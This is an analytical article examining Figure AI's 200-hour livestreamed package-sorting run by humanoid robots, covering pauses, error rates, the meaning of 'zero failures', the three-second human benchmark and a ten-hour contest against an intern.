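The dates suggest that the timer ran continuously. Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, says the run lasted from 14 to 22 May. If those are Korean dates, they match a start on the morning of 13 May in California and an end 200 hours later, on the morning of 22 May in Seoul. If the timer had left out 20 hours of pauses, the run would have ended on 23 May in Korea. The dates can't rule out an omission of a few hours.

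### The slower stretches on the livestream

Figure said that the first 30 hours had no downtime, according to Jungco, and Adcock told Bloomberg that there had been almost none in about 50 hours. But an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses*, mentions occasional pauses for errors. Particle.news' *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run* says reporters noticed brief pauses and movements that were at times slower than a person's. Both accounts can be true if Figure used "downtime" much as it used "failure", to mean a stop that the robots could not end by themselves.

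Failed grasps were one visible cause of delay. El Output reports that a robot would sometimes fail to pick up a package and go on to the next one. It also describes hesitant and somewhat erratic movements when a package was dented, slippery or slightly out of position. When a robot misses a package, it loses the time it spent reaching and has to open its hand and reach again. Two or three misses in a row could take as long as handling several packages normally.

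The robots also lost time when they had to start a package again. Thousand Miles AI describes robots that missed a barcode, restarted the handling cycle and recovered. A full reset probably takes longer. Fox News noted that a robot that can reset itself is much more useful than one that needs a person every few minutes. Even so, automatic resets take time and lower the robots' average pace.

Handovers also interrupted the work. Timm saw one every hour on the first day, while Adcock described one every four hours. Asia Business Daily reports that three robots worked eight hours each, which must be each robot's daily total, since no charge lasts that long.

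Some packages took longer even when nothing went wrong. In *I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages* (2026), the blogger James Pain describes a robot leaning forward to reach packages slightly too far away on the chute that fed it, and lifting its left arm to avoid hitting a metal wall. Adcock had said that the robot lifts its arm this way every time it turns for packages, so that movement is part of the normal cycle. Asia Business Daily reported that the robots also used one hand for light, plastic-wrapped items and both hands for larger boxes. A small bag at the near end of the chute should therefore take less time than a large box at the far end.

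None of these accounts includes the number or length of pauses, resets or handovers, so the lost time can only be estimated by comparing the average pace with an assumed pace for uninterrupted work.

### How much time the pauses could have taken

If the robots took 2.6 seconds per package when nothing interrupted them, 249,560 packages would take about 180 hours. The remaining 20 hours, a tenth of the run, would have gone on pauses, resets, handovers and failed grasps. The 2.6 seconds is only an illustration, because Figure hasn't published its robots' uninterrupted pace. It is within the range of roughly 2 to 3 seconds on Polymarket's page, which doesn't say who measured it.

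The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed pace:

| Assumed uninterrupted pace | Hours of handling | Hours lost | Minutes lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 seconds | 194 | 6 | 2 |
| 2.6 seconds | 180 | 20 | 6 |
| 2.4 seconds | 166 | 34 | 10 |

Changing the assumed pace by 0.2 seconds per package changes the estimated lost time by about 14 hours. In the ten-hour contest with an intern, the robots averaged 2.83 seconds per package. If the work was the same, they could have handled the livestream's 249,560 packages in 196 hours or less, so at least four hours of the livestream would have been lost to delays beyond those in the contest. The total lost time would be larger, because the contest average presumably includes some pauses too.

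A robot can stop visibly and still average less than three seconds per package. At 2.6 seconds each, it handles 100 packages in 4 minutes and 20 seconds. It can then pause for 28 seconds and match the average for the whole run. A viewer who tuned in during the pause would see a robot doing nothing, even though it had worked well ahead of Adcock's claimed pace for the previous four minutes.

Long stops probably didn't account for most of a 20-hour loss. If there were 200 handovers, one an hour, and each took 30 seconds, they would have used less than two hours. Filling the other 18 hours with 20-second resets would have taken more than 3,200 of them, or about one every four minutes, but Adcock had told viewers to expect resets only occasionally. Either the robots lost much of the time in short fumbles and hesitations, or their uninterrupted pace was slower than 2.6 seconds per package and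 they lost less than 20 hours.

The robots may also have looked slower than they were. TechRadar reported that some commenters doubted they were anywhere near human speed. A viewer who follows one package from the chute to the belt sees how long that package takes, but the pace depends on the interval between packages. That interval can be shorter because the robot can push one package along while reaching for another, as Figure described in its 2025 report. If each package takes four seconds from first touch to release, but the robot starts a new one every three seconds, the station handles 1,200 an hour.

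### What a warehouse would need besides the average

A warehouse can use an average to plan the number of packages per shift, but it also has to know how the delays are distributed. At 2.885 seconds per package, a station handles about 9,980 packages in eight hours. If its uninterrupted pace were 2.6 seconds, it could lose 47 minutes and still reach that number. A robot might lose that time in about 950 hesitations of three seconds each, which would barely affect the next machine on the line, or in a single 47-minute stop. Nearly 1,000 packages would arrive during that stop, and someone would have to find room for them or send them to another station.

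Even a much shorter stop can take a long time to make up. If packages arrive at a steady 1,248 an hour and the robot stops for five minutes, 104 of them pile up. When it restarts at 2.6 seconds per package, it handles 1,385 an hour, only 137 more than are arriving, so it needs about 46 minutes to clear the queue. A second stop during that time makes the queue longer. A warehouse that wanted short queues would have to send this robot fewer packages an hour than it handles on average.

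On the livestream, packages queued in the chute while the robot paused, so pauses slowed the robot down but didn't make it miss any packages. If the packages moved past on a belt that didn't stop, about seven would go by during a 20-second reset. The robot couldn't catch up by working faster afterwards, because those packages would already be out of reach. Its seconds per package would also overstate its performance, because that measure leaves out the packages it missed.

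The machines further along the belt also need the packages to be fairly evenly spaced. If a robot places three packages quickly and then pauses for six seconds, its average may be fine, but part of the belt runs empty. A person working at an uneven pace causes the same problem, so a fair comparison would need the range of times per package for both.

Figure published the total count and the length of the run. It didn't publish the longest stop, the number or length of the resets, how much the time varied from one package to the next, or how many packages the robots failed to pick up. Its 2025 report on the older robot gave average times but not how widely they varied.

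A recording of the livestream should provide much of the missing information, because the counter and the timer were both on screen. The time between counts gives the interval between packages, and the longest interval gives the longest stop. Software that reads numbers from video could extract all 249,560 intervals if the counter updated after every package rather than in batches.

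## Errors and the number of packages placed correctly

The robots averaged 2.885 seconds per package, so they had to place at least 96.2 percent of packages correctly to give the scanner one readable barcode every three seconds. Figure never published the share they placed correctly. Livestream viewers saw barcodes facing the wrong way and packages falling off the belt, but their accounts are too imprecise to show whether the robots reached 96.2 percent.

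### What "zero failures" covered

News coverage often did not distinguish between failures, hardware faults and handling errors. A failure, as Figure uses the term, stops the robots doing the job, and Adcock counted only these. A hardware fault is a broken or malfunctioning part in one robot. A handling error occurs when a robot drops a package, knocks it off the belt or places it with the barcode facing the wrong way.

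heise online, for example, described the run as "200 hours without a hardware problem" and then as a run without a single failure, as if the two were the same. OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* reported that the stream would continue until a robot physically broke down. But another robot could replace a broken one, so Adcock's count could stay at zero even after a hardware fault.

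There is less evidence for the separate claim that no hardware failed. Both heise online and the Interesting Engineering article quoted by Human Progress made it in their own words, without citing a repair record. Frank may have left the rotation on the second day because of a fault or for routine maintenance.

Polymarket needed a stricter definition to settle bets on how long the robots would last. According to Polymarket Explorer's *How long will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure?*, a failure began when the on-screen package counter didn't rise for two minutes. The table compares the definitions, but Figure's is inferred from Adcock's remarks because the company published none.

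| Event | Failure in Figure's sense | Hardware fault | Failure under Polymarket's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barcode faces the wrong way | No | No | No |
| A package lands on the floor | No | No | No |
| A robot gets stuck and resets itself in 20 seconds | No | No | No |
| A robot with a broken part leaves and another quickly takes over | Apparently not | Yes | No |
| No package reaches the belt for two minutes, then work resumes | Apparently not | Not necessarily | Yes |

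The robots may have failed Polymarket's test. Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run for at least 200 hours without failure?* (2026), a page that tracks the betting, shows the price of "yes" falling by about 63 cents in an hour, to 1 cent, late on 17 May in California, when the run was at about hour 109. Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run between 100 and 200 hours without failure?* shows that outcome at 99 cents. Neither page gives the cause. Traders may have just seen the counter stand still for two minutes, or they may have heard a rumour that Figure would end the run early. The market was small enough for a few people to move the price.

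A two-minute stop would have reduced the station's total by about 42 packages, too few to affect the average pace. It would also be consistent with Adcock's claim if the robots resumed by themselves.

The robots may not always have recovered without human help. Pain thought that someone off camera was nudging packages down the chute with what looked like a broom handle when the robot got stuck. He offered this only as an impression, and the news reports don't mention it. If he was right, Adcock's denial of teleoperation could still be true, since nobody would have been controlling the robot. But the person's help might have ended some stops before they became failures.

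### The errors people saw

The robots seem to have made more errors with boxes than with bags. A few hours into the run, Timm wrote that they were almost perfect with soft packages but had placed many boxes with the label facing sideways. Thomas Messerschmidt, who forwarded Timm's messages to another robotics list, noticed the same problem with cube-shaped boxes the next day. Virani suggested that the robots were placing the labels face down on purpose, but Messerschmidt replied that the labels on several boxes had not ended up face down.

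This pattern is plausible because a box, unlike a flat bag, can land with its label on the side if the robot turns it the wrong way. The overall rate would then depend on the mix of packages. If the robots placed 99 percent of bags and 85 percent of boxes correctly, they would get 92 percent right with equal numbers of each. With four bags for every box, they would get 96.2 percent right, even though they were no better at handling either type.

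Other viewers saw few errors. TechRadar's reporter, who watched part of the first shift, wrote that the robots had sorted everything correctly "bar a couple of exceptions". Virani counted one error, involving a bag, in five minutes. At the average pace, he would have seen about 104 packages, which implies that roughly 99 percent were placed correctly. But a sample that small proves little. If the robots misplaced 3 percent of packages at random, a five-minute viewer would still have about a one in six chance of seeing no more than one error.

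Several people saw packages leave the belt. Timm saw a soft package fall off the side, and heise online reported that a robot dropped one on the floor. Pain, writing a week into the run, estimated that the robot flung one in every hundred off the belt. He didn't say how he arrived at that number, so it may be partly a figure of speech. At that rate, about 2,500 packages would have fallen over the full run, or 12 an hour. If Figure was circulating a fixed set of packages, someone must have been putting the fallen ones back, or the supply would have run down.

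He also described errors that slowed the robot without causing it to misplace or drop a package. The robot often misjudged depth and closed its hand about an inch short. After five or six misses in a row, it raised its arms to chest height, repositioned its feet and started again. When the packages lay in an unusual arrangement, it sometimes wavered between them until one shifted or the robot reset itself. The average of 2.885 seconds already includes this lost time, so it needs adjusting only for misplaced and fallen packages.

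The recording could provide a much better estimate. If the true rate is around 95 percent, a sample of about 1,800 packages would measure it to within one percentage point. That is an hour and a half of footage, ideally in short clips from different days. A viewer would count every package with a visible label as an error, but would miss labels on the side facing away from the camera.

### Ayanna Howard's assessment

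Ayanna Howard, who works on robotics, artificial intelligence and how people interact with computers, gave the most prominent outside opinion on the robots' accuracy. Motorola Solutions' *Dr. Ayanna Howard* says she was dean of engineering at Ohio State until July 2026 and is now president of Spelman College. Business Insider published her comments on 15 May, according to AI Brief's *Figure AI turns a package-sorting robot into a 24-hour livestream test* (2026), so she was judging little more than the first day of the run.

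According to Humanoid Guide's summary of the article, Howard was impressed that the robots appeared to have worked for so long without a failure, but she thought they looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for a real logistics operation. She thought so partly because they made mistakes, leaving barcodes facing the wrong way and knocking a package off the conveyor, and partly because they were doing so little of the sorting work.

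The robots kept working for about another week, which strengthens the favourable part of her assessment. Nothing published shows whether their accuracy changed. She based her criticism on errors she saw in the stream rather than on a measured error rate, but it agrees with what Timm, Messerschmidt and Pain saw. In her reported comments, she didn't dispute the robots' speed.

The Machine Herald found the "science project" remark in Crypto Briefing and the Seoul Economic Daily. The shared wording suggests both were repeating the Business Insider interview, so the opinion probably comes from a single expert.

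### The reported 90 percent and 0.3 percent

No rate was published, but two other percentages circulated. The first comes from the Bloomberg story in The Star, which reported that Adcock's goal was for the robots to succeed 90 percent of the time when flipping packages for barcode scanning. The story gives no measured success rate.

The 90 percent target is odd because Figure had already reported 94.4 percent correct placement for an older robot in 2025. Adcock may have been counting only the packages that needed flipping. If half of them arrived with the barcode already underneath and the robots left those alone, 90 percent success on the other half would mean 95 percent correct placement overall. The livestream may also have been harder than the 2025 tests, or the story may have shortened what he said. The wording suggests that the robots hadn't yet reached 90 percent on whatever measure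 he meant.

The second number is a "breakage rate" of 0.3 percent. The Machine Herald traced it to the outlet BigGo Finance and did not find it in other coverage or in Figure's published material. If it means damaged packages, it would amount to about 750 over the full run and would not measure which way the barcodes faced. If it means packages that fell off the belt, it is less than a third of Pain's estimate.

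Neither number can be confirmed, and neither measures the share of packages placed correctly during the run. 81 hours in, The Machine Herald listed the share of misplaced parcels among the things Figure hadn't disclosed. The company's closing totals didn't include it either.

### Seconds per correct package

Dividing the seconds per package by the correct-placement rate gives the seconds per correctly placed package. The table shows this result for the livestream average, using assumed correct-placement rates.

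| Assumed correct-placement rate | Seconds per correct package | Correct packages per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.91 | 1,235 |
| 96.2% | 3.00 | 1,200 |
| 95% | 3.04 | 1,185 |
| 90% | 3.21 | 1,123 |

If the robots matched the accuracy of about 95 percent that Figure headlined in 2025, they took just over three seconds per correct package. At 90 percent accuracy, they were about 7 percent slower than three seconds per correct package.

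These figures assume that the on-screen counter included wrongly placed packages. If it counted only successful scans, the 2.885 seconds would already be the time per correct package.

People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison has to divide the human time per package by the share of packages people place correctly. Figure hasn't published that share for this job. If a person takes 3.0 seconds per package and places 98 percent correctly, they need 3.06 seconds per correct package, and the robots would match that by placing 94.2 percent correctly. Whatever the person's accuracy, the robots' accuracy can be up to 3.8 percent lower in relative terms before they lose the lead from their faster pace.

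Of Figure's two best 2025 versions, the less accurate one placed more packages correctly in the same amount of time because it was faster. The smaller network took 4.31 seconds per package with 94.4 percent accuracy, or 4.57 seconds per correctly placed package. The larger one took 4.05 seconds per package with a little over 92 percent accuracy, or at most 4.40 seconds per correctly placed package. At that speed of 4.05 seconds, it would have kept its advantage at any accuracy above 88.7 percent.

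In an hour, the larger network placed about 29 more packages correctly than the smaller one, but at 92 percent accuracy it also placed about 24 more incorrectly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much it costs to correct a misplaced package.

### What an unread barcode costs

A misplaced package can take considerably more work in a sorting centre than handling one more package, which is all that dividing by the correct-placement rate accounts for. Koomen (2024), a senior researcher at the logistics technology company Prime Vision, writes that when the cameras can't read a barcode, the centre can send the package round again for another scan, which takes up space that a new package could have used. If the second scan also fails, a worker has to scan the package by hand or type in its number, print and attach a new label, and put the package back into the system.

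Koomen gives the hypothetical example of a centre that handles 40,000 packages an hour and rejects 5 percent of them, leaving 2,000 an hour for people to deal with. At 20 seconds each, this takes 11 employees. Prime Vision sells software for reading damaged barcodes, so it has an interest in making the problem look expensive. A package that is just lying the wrong way up should also take less time than one with a torn label, because the worker doesn't need to print anything.

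Still, at the same 20 seconds per correction, errors could quickly use up the labour that a robot saves. At the livestream's pace and 95 percent correct placement, one station would produce about 62 misplaced packages an hour, and a worker would spend about 21 minutes putting them right. The corrections would take 42 minutes of every hour at 90 percent and four minutes at 99 percent. On a line like this, improving from 95 to 99 percent would matter far more than cutting a tenth of a second from the handling time.

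Which of the 2025 versions is better also depends on how long a worker takes to correct an error. The larger network saved 0.26 seconds per package but misplaced up to 2.4 more packages in every hundred. If a second of a worker's time is worth the same as a second of the robot's, the larger network is better only when a correction takes less than about 11 seconds.

All of this assumes that the scanner reads only the underside of the package. Koomen says that sorting centres typically place five cameras around the belt. If cameras covered all six sides of a box, the scanner would still read a label facing sideways. If they covered five sides, including the underside, it would miss only labels on the remaining side. If the robots' errors were spread evenly over the five wrong sides, the 5 percent of packages misplaced would leave only 1 percent of all packages unread, and correction time would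 fall from 21 minutes to about four.

The five cameras may instead cover the top and the four sides, since the belt blocks the view from below. They would then be unable to read a barcode only when it faced down, so the packages the robots had correctly placed barcode-down would be rejected. In a centre with cameras on every side, neither robots nor people would need to turn the packages. Both could then work faster than they do at Figure's belt, though not necessarily by the same amount.

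Someone has to pick up packages that fall on the floor, however the cameras are arranged. If Pain is roughly right that one package in a hundred falls, this would happen about every five minutes for each robot on the line.

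## Where the three-second human benchmark comes from

Adcock's claim of human parity compares the robots' speed with a human benchmark of three seconds per package, and there is much less evidence for the benchmark than for the robots' speed. The reports that cite the benchmark either attribute it to Adcock or give no source. Recorded rates for similar parcel work suggest that three seconds per package is a fast pace to sustain, but those jobs differ from the one on the livestream.

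### What Adcock said

A day into the run, Adcock said that humans average about three seconds per package, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run*. TechRadar qualified the figure with "apparently", while Glitchwire stated it as fact without attributing it to anyone. The Star's phrase "roughly human speed of about three seconds per package" could describe either the people's pace or the robots'.

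None of these four reports names a customer or a time study, or gives the number of people timed. The word "average" implies that somebody timed several workers, but it doesn't indicate which workers or whether the time included their breaks.

Figure didn't give a time per package for human workers in its 2025 logistics reports either. In June 2025 it described the older robot, at 4.05 seconds per package, as close to human-level speed. That robot handled 26 percent fewer packages an hour than a person taking three seconds per package would, so Figure was either using "close" loosely or assuming a slower human pace.

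The three-second benchmark may have come from a customer. Figure called package handling a commercial use case in February 2025, and Fortune later reported on possible work for the parcel carrier UPS, which declined to discuss "specific or potential vendor partners". A carrier would know how fast its workers are and might not want that number published. Figure could also have timed its own staff at the belt. Either would be a reasonable basis for the claim if Figure explained it.

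### How engineers set a standard time

Industrial engineers distinguish the pace they observe from the pace they expect a trained worker to keep up. They call the second one the *standard time*:

standard time = observed time × performance rating × (1 + allowance)

The observed time is the average over many timed repetitions. The performance rating corrects for the particular worker's speed, where 100 percent is the engineer's idea of a normal pace. Suppose a quick worker takes 2.2 seconds per package and the engineer rates her at 115 percent, while a slower one takes 2.8 seconds and is rated at 90 percent. Multiplying each time by its rating gives 2.53 and 2.52 seconds, so the result depends little on which worker was timed, though it does depend on the engineer's judgement.

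The allowance adds time for rest, personal needs and small unavoidable delays, such as a gap in the supply of packages. Engineers usually treat meal breaks separately. If the observed time is 2.5 seconds, the rating is 100 percent and the allowance is 15 percent, the standard time is 2.5 × 1.00 × 1.15 = 2.88 seconds, or about 1,250 packages an hour. This is almost exactly the robots' average on the livestream.

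Small changes to the inputs bring the result to about three seconds. An allowance of 20 percent gives 3.00 seconds, and a rating of 105 percent with the original allowance gives 3.02. Adcock's figure could therefore be a standard time for people who handle a package in about 2.5 seconds. It could also be a raw observed time, which a 15 percent allowance would raise to 3.45 seconds. The robots' throughput was 4 percent higher than the human pace in the first case and 20 percent higher in the second.

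*The Impact of Physiological and Psychological Fatigue on Work Efficiency* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how much rest parcel work requires. In the study, 15 students with parcel-sorting experience worked for 30 minutes, rested until their muscle activity and skin conductance had settled, and then worked for another 30 minutes. The rest took about 415 seconds on average. One such rest per hour of work is an allowance of about 12 percent, and one per half-hour is 23 percent. The 15 percent in the example falls between them, although the students were carrying boxes, some of them over 3 kilograms, and lighter packages might require less rest.

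### One person at three different paces

Even without a rating or an allowance, the same person can have several accurate averages, depending on the period measured. For example, a worker might handle a package every 2.5 seconds in their best five minutes. Over seven hours at the belt, fumbles and tiredness might slow the average to 2.8 seconds, for a total of 9,000 packages. If the shift lasts eight hours including breaks, the average over the whole shift is 3.2 seconds.

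At 2.885 seconds per package, the livestreamed robots would be slower than this person's peak pace, slightly slower than the working-time average, and well ahead of the whole-shift average. Adcock's three-second figure could refer to any of these three measures.

The differences can be much larger in real workplaces. Sala, Lopomo and colleagues (2022), in *Pinch Grip per SE Is Not an Occupational Risk Factor*, studied the 15 people who sorted envelopes and small packages at an international logistics company. Each sorted about 1,000 items in 105 minutes of repetitive work, or one every 6.3 seconds. They spent the other half of their 210-minute shift preparing the workstation, configuring software and fetching supplies, so the average over the whole shift was 12.6 seconds per item. A robot that couldn't do that preparation would look faster if it took less than 6.3 seconds per item, but the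 company would still have to pay someone to do the preparation.

### Recorded rates for parcel work

The closest published match to the livestreamed job is work on the US Postal Service's Small Package Sorting System, where employees feed packages into each machine at five induction stations. The goal for each machine is 4,500 packages an hour. A USPS Office of Inspector General audit (2017) found that machines exceeded this goal by about 5 percent on average from January 2016 to July 2017.

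If employees staffed all five stations, each fed about 945 packages an hour, or one every 3.8 seconds. If they staffed only four, the pace was one every 3.05 seconds, almost the same as Adcock's figure. We can't determine from the machine's total how many stations were staffed. Both figures also include any time a station stood idle, so employees may have worked faster while they were feeding packages.

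A follow-up audit by the USPS Office of Inspector General gives a second goal for the same machine, 385 packages per employee workhour. That is 9.4 seconds per package, while the machine goal implies 4.0 seconds with five stations. At 385 per workhour, sorting 4,500 packages an hour takes nearly 12 people, including the five at the stations. The others presumably bring packages and empty the machine's 196 bins, so comparing one robot at a belt with the 385 goal would credit the robot with work it doesn't do.

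Other records are further from the job:

- The students in the experiment by Li and colleagues took the nearest box from a table, carried it 0.8 metres and placed it in one of three areas. Walking accounts for some of their time, and so does choosing the right area.
- The envelope sorters picked up each item with one hand, scanned it with a device worn on the other and filed it in a binder.
- *Order picking*, collecting the items for a customer's order, can be faster. *Adjustments in Shoulder and Back Kinematics during Repetitive Palletizing Tasks* cites up to 1,000 picks per person-hour, but only at some locations.
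- *Stow* (2025), a paper on Amazon's robots for packing items into fabric storage pods, reports that people averaged 243 items an hour. They had to find space for each item, sometimes crouching or climbing a step ladder.

The table compares these rates. The times in seconds are calculated from the published counts.

| Source | Work | Label turning | Period observed | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
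| USPS Office of Inspector General | Feeding small packages into a sorter | Not mentioned | 19 months | 3.8 with five stations staffed, 3.05 with four |
| *Adjustments in Shoulder and Back Kinematics during Repetitive Palletizing Tasks* | Order picking at the fastest sites | Not mentioned | Not given | 3.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Carrying boxes to one of three areas | Not mentioned | 60 minutes without a break | 5.9 |
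| Sala and colleagues | Scanning and filing envelopes and small packages | Not mentioned | 105 minutes of repetitive work | 6.3 |
| *Stow* | Packing items into storage pods | Not mentioned | One month | 14.8 |

None of these sources describes people turning packages so that the label faces down. A postal worker who also had to turn every package would presumably be slower than the table shows. But a person working at Figure's belt wouldn't have to do the walking, filing and searching that slowed the other workers.

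A parcel carrier that hired Dexterity to automate induction called about 2,000 picks an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds, "super human", which suggests it didn't expect its workers to reach that rate.

### How fatigue and strain limit the pace

A pace measured over a few minutes can overstate what a person does in an hour. When the students in Li's experiment worked for 60 minutes without a break, their pace eventually fell to about 42 boxes per five minutes. With a break halfway through, they handled 56 to 61 boxes per five minutes in the second half-hour. Without the break, their pace therefore fell at least a quarter below what they managed with one. If a person at Figure's belt started at 2.5 seconds per package and their pace fell by a quarter, they would end up taking 3.3 seconds per package.

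Between about the tenth and twenty-fifth minutes, the students changed how they moved, shifting the load to different muscles, and their count recovered for a while. The later decline coincided with signs of both mental and muscular fatigue. Some reported dizziness, blurred vision and trouble concentrating, which would matter at a belt where the worker has to find a barcode every few seconds.

Even with the rest counted as part of the session, the students handled 10.40 boxes a minute when they took a break, compared with 10.23 when they worked straight through. However, every student did the session without a break first and the one with a break a month later, so practice may explain some of the gain. An hour-long test is also short compared with a sorter's working day, which Li and colleagues note is often eight to twelve hours. Experienced sorters may work more slowly at first to save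 energy for the end of the day.

Injury is a separate limit, because a person can keep up a pace for weeks before it causes harm. At three seconds per package, a worker reaches, grasps and releases 8,400 times in seven hours at the belt. The study of repetitive palletizing lists frequent bending and lifting as risk factors for lower back pain. It also reports that US workers who missed work in 2020 because of muscle and joint injuries needed a median of 14 days to return.

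Light packages may strain the hands less than the repetition suggests. Sala and colleagues found that holding a 100-gram or 500-gram envelope between finger and thumb took only 4 to 5 percent of a worker's maximum pinch force. They consider anything below 10 percent free of overload. But they measured this with the forearm resting on a table, in people who normally handled an item every 6.3 seconds. Figure's benchmark is about twice as fast, and the worker also has to rotate the package.

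Neither Li's nor Sala's study compared injuries among people working at different speeds, so they can't show whether three seconds per package is a safe pace. An engineer's allowance gives people time to recover during the day, but it doesn't show whether years of work at that pace would injure their wrists.

### Whether three seconds is a fair figure

Three seconds is more likely to be fast than slow for a person doing this job all day. It is at the quick end of the postal estimate and faster than the order-picking rate that only some sites reach. The intern who raced the robots averaged 2.79 seconds over ten hours, according to ForkLog (2026), so the pace is possible. But that was one person in a publicised contest, and the evidence is too thin to say that three seconds is typical.

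If three seconds is faster than people typically work, the benchmark understates the robots' advantage. Against a worker who averaged four seconds per package, the robots' throughput would be 39 percent higher rather than 4 percent. Adcock could have chosen an easier benchmark, which is a fair defence of his number. A round figure also makes sense when the pace depends on the mix of boxes and bags, because a human average of 3.04 seconds at one site would be wrong at another. Anyone with a watch can also check whether a robot handles 1,200 packages an hour.

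Robotics researchers have used round figures before. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016), a paper on a contest in which robots picked products from shelves, put the human rate at about 400 items an hour on a harder version of the task. The best robot managed about 30. The gap was about thirteenfold, so it didn't matter whether the true human rate was 350 or 450.

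The robots on Figure's belt were 0.115 seconds per package faster than the three-second benchmark, but "about three seconds" could reasonably mean anything from 2.75 to 3.25. Measured in packages per hour, the robots were 5 percent slower than people if people take 2.75 seconds, and 13 percent faster if they take 3.25. The benchmark is precise enough to show that the robots' speed was in the same range as a person's, but not which was faster.

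Amazon has a firmer benchmark. The incoming items and the space left in the pods affect speed, so *Stow* compared robots with people working on the same floor during the same month. The robots averaged 224 items an hour, 8 percent fewer than the people. People's speeds varied more because they were quick with small items and slow with large ones.

Figure could do something similar at its own belt without much effort. If a person's time per package has a standard deviation of one second, timing 400 packages, or about 20 minutes of work, would give that person's average to within about 0.1 seconds. People differ by more than that, so Figure would need to time perhaps a dozen experienced workers, at several points in a normal shift and with the same packages the robots handled.

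## The ten-hour contest between the robots and an intern

On 17 May 2026, the fifth day of the livestream, Figure had one of its interns do the same job as the robots for ten hours. He handled 12,924 packages and the robots handled 12,732, so he won by 192, or 1.5 percent. Figure reported averages of 2.79 seconds per package for him and 2.83 for the robots.

His average includes the time he spent on breaks. If he took the minimum breaks that California law requires, he averaged about 2.55 seconds per package while working, and the robots' throughput was about 10 percent lower than his.

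### The rules and the two sides

The intern was Aimé Gérard, whom most reports call Aime. Adcock announced the contest with the words "We got bored. Time for Man vs. Machine", according to ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest*. The winner was whoever handled more packages in ten hours.

Only the robots worked continuously. Gérard had meal breaks and paid rest breaks under California labour law, according to BeInCrypto's *Human Intern Beats Figure AI’s Humanoid Robot in 10-Hour Contest*, although the article also describes both sides as working continuously.

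The intern competed against a rotating team of robots, although several reports, including one by ProPakistani, describe a single robot. ForkLog reported that one robot replaced another after about an hour and that the next change came more than three hours later, while Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test* put the changes at about one an hour. The score therefore measures the station's performance and doesn't show whether one Figure 03 could have worked for all ten hours.

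Live in the Future dates the contest to 18 May, the date of Adcock's post with the result, while Imperatrice (2026), in *« C'est la dernière fois qu'un humain gagnera »*, gives 17 May. The robots had already been working for about four days and continued afterwards, although Live in the Future calls the contest a sprint before the marathon. They were about 2 percent faster on average during the contest than over the full 200 hours.

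Nobody reported whether the robots and the intern had the same mix of boxes and bags, or whether packages reached them at the same rate. The margin was 1.5 percent, so a slight difference in either could have decided the contest.

### How the lead changed

ForkLog reports that many people bet on the robots on Polymarket, expecting Gérard to tire and slow down. It says that he did, but he still won.

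BeInCrypto reported that the robots overtook the intern around hour five, after he took a bathroom break. Digital Today says that they also moved ahead briefly during his legally required breaks, and that he later regained and extended his lead.

A short break could change who was ahead, because Gérard gained on the robots slowly. Based on the final counts, the robots handled about 21 packages a minute. If Gérard worked at a steady 2.55 seconds per package, he handled about 23.5, gaining only two or three on them each minute. At that rate, he needed about nine minutes to make up for one minute away from the belt.

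At that rate, a 30-minute lunch would have set him back about 640 packages, and he would have needed more than four and a half hours of work to make them up. California law requires lunch to start by the end of the fifth hour of work. If he had taken it by then, he would have been almost level with the robots, and a five-minute bathroom break would have put him about 140 packages behind.

He would then have needed about an hour to catch up, or nearly three hours if he had already taken a ten-minute rest break. Digital Today described the robots' lead as brief, which suggests that he was not that far behind. This would make sense if he worked faster than his average early on and slowed down later, as ForkLog reported.

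### His pace without the breaks

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds. Dividing by each total gives the published averages:

- Gérard: 36,000 ÷ 12,924 = 2.79 seconds per package
- The robots: 36,000 ÷ 12,732 = 2.83 seconds per package

Figure therefore used elapsed time for both sides. If it had stopped the clock during Gérard's breaks, his average would have been noticeably lower.

The intern's lunch lasted about half an hour, but Figure hasn't published how long his other breaks were. California requires a meal break of at least 30 minutes for anyone who works more than five hours, and a second for anyone who works more than ten. It also requires a paid ten-minute rest break for every four hours of work or major part of four hours. A ten-hour shift that includes lunch therefore requires at least one meal break and two rest breaks, or 50 minutes in total.

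That leaves 33,000 seconds of work, or 2.55 seconds per package. The table shows how the result depends on which breaks are left out. The robots' average is 2.83 seconds in every row. All the results are calculated from the published totals and are not Figure's own numbers.

| Time counted for Gérard | Length | His seconds per package | Robots' throughput compared with his |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole contest | 10 h | 2.79 | 1.5% lower |
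| Without a 30-minute lunch | 9 h 30 min | 2.65 | 6.4% lower |
| Without lunch and two rest breaks | 9 h 10 min | 2.55 | 9.7% lower |
| Without a second 30-minute meal as well | 8 h 40 min | 2.41 | 14.6% lower |

The last row includes a second meal break because BeInCrypto and ProPakistani both mention "meal breaks" in the plural. They may only have been describing his legal rights, but if he did take a second meal break, he was even faster at the belt. Any bathroom break outside his rest breaks would also lower his working time per package. If he took all the breaks he was entitled to, the estimate of 2.55 seconds is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

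The robots had no scheduled breaks to leave out, but they lost time when they changed places. If they made nine handovers of 30 seconds each, leaving those out would lower their average to 2.81 seconds per package, and their throughput would still be 9 percent below the intern's.

### Output per shift and speed at the task

Gérard's 2.79 seconds is the right number for working out how much one warehouse station produces in a ten-hour shift. If the station stands empty while its worker eats lunch, using a person there means losing the packages that would have been handled in that time. The robots nearly matched him on this measure.

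Gérard's breaks shouldn't count when comparing how fast each side does the job, so 2.55 seconds per package is the better number. Many warehouses also have someone who can take over during breaks. If a relief worker had kept up Gérard's working pace for the missing 50 minutes, the human side would have handled about 14,100 packages, nearly 1,400 more than the robots. That comparison is arguably more even, since Figure was already relieving its robots.

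With his breaks excluded, Gérard was considerably faster than the robots, and the score was close because they kept going while he was away. Most coverage instead treated the gap of 0.04 seconds per package, which includes his breaks, as the difference in speed, and Humanoid Guide inferred that consistency and endurance had decided the contest, "rather than any large difference in raw cycle speed".

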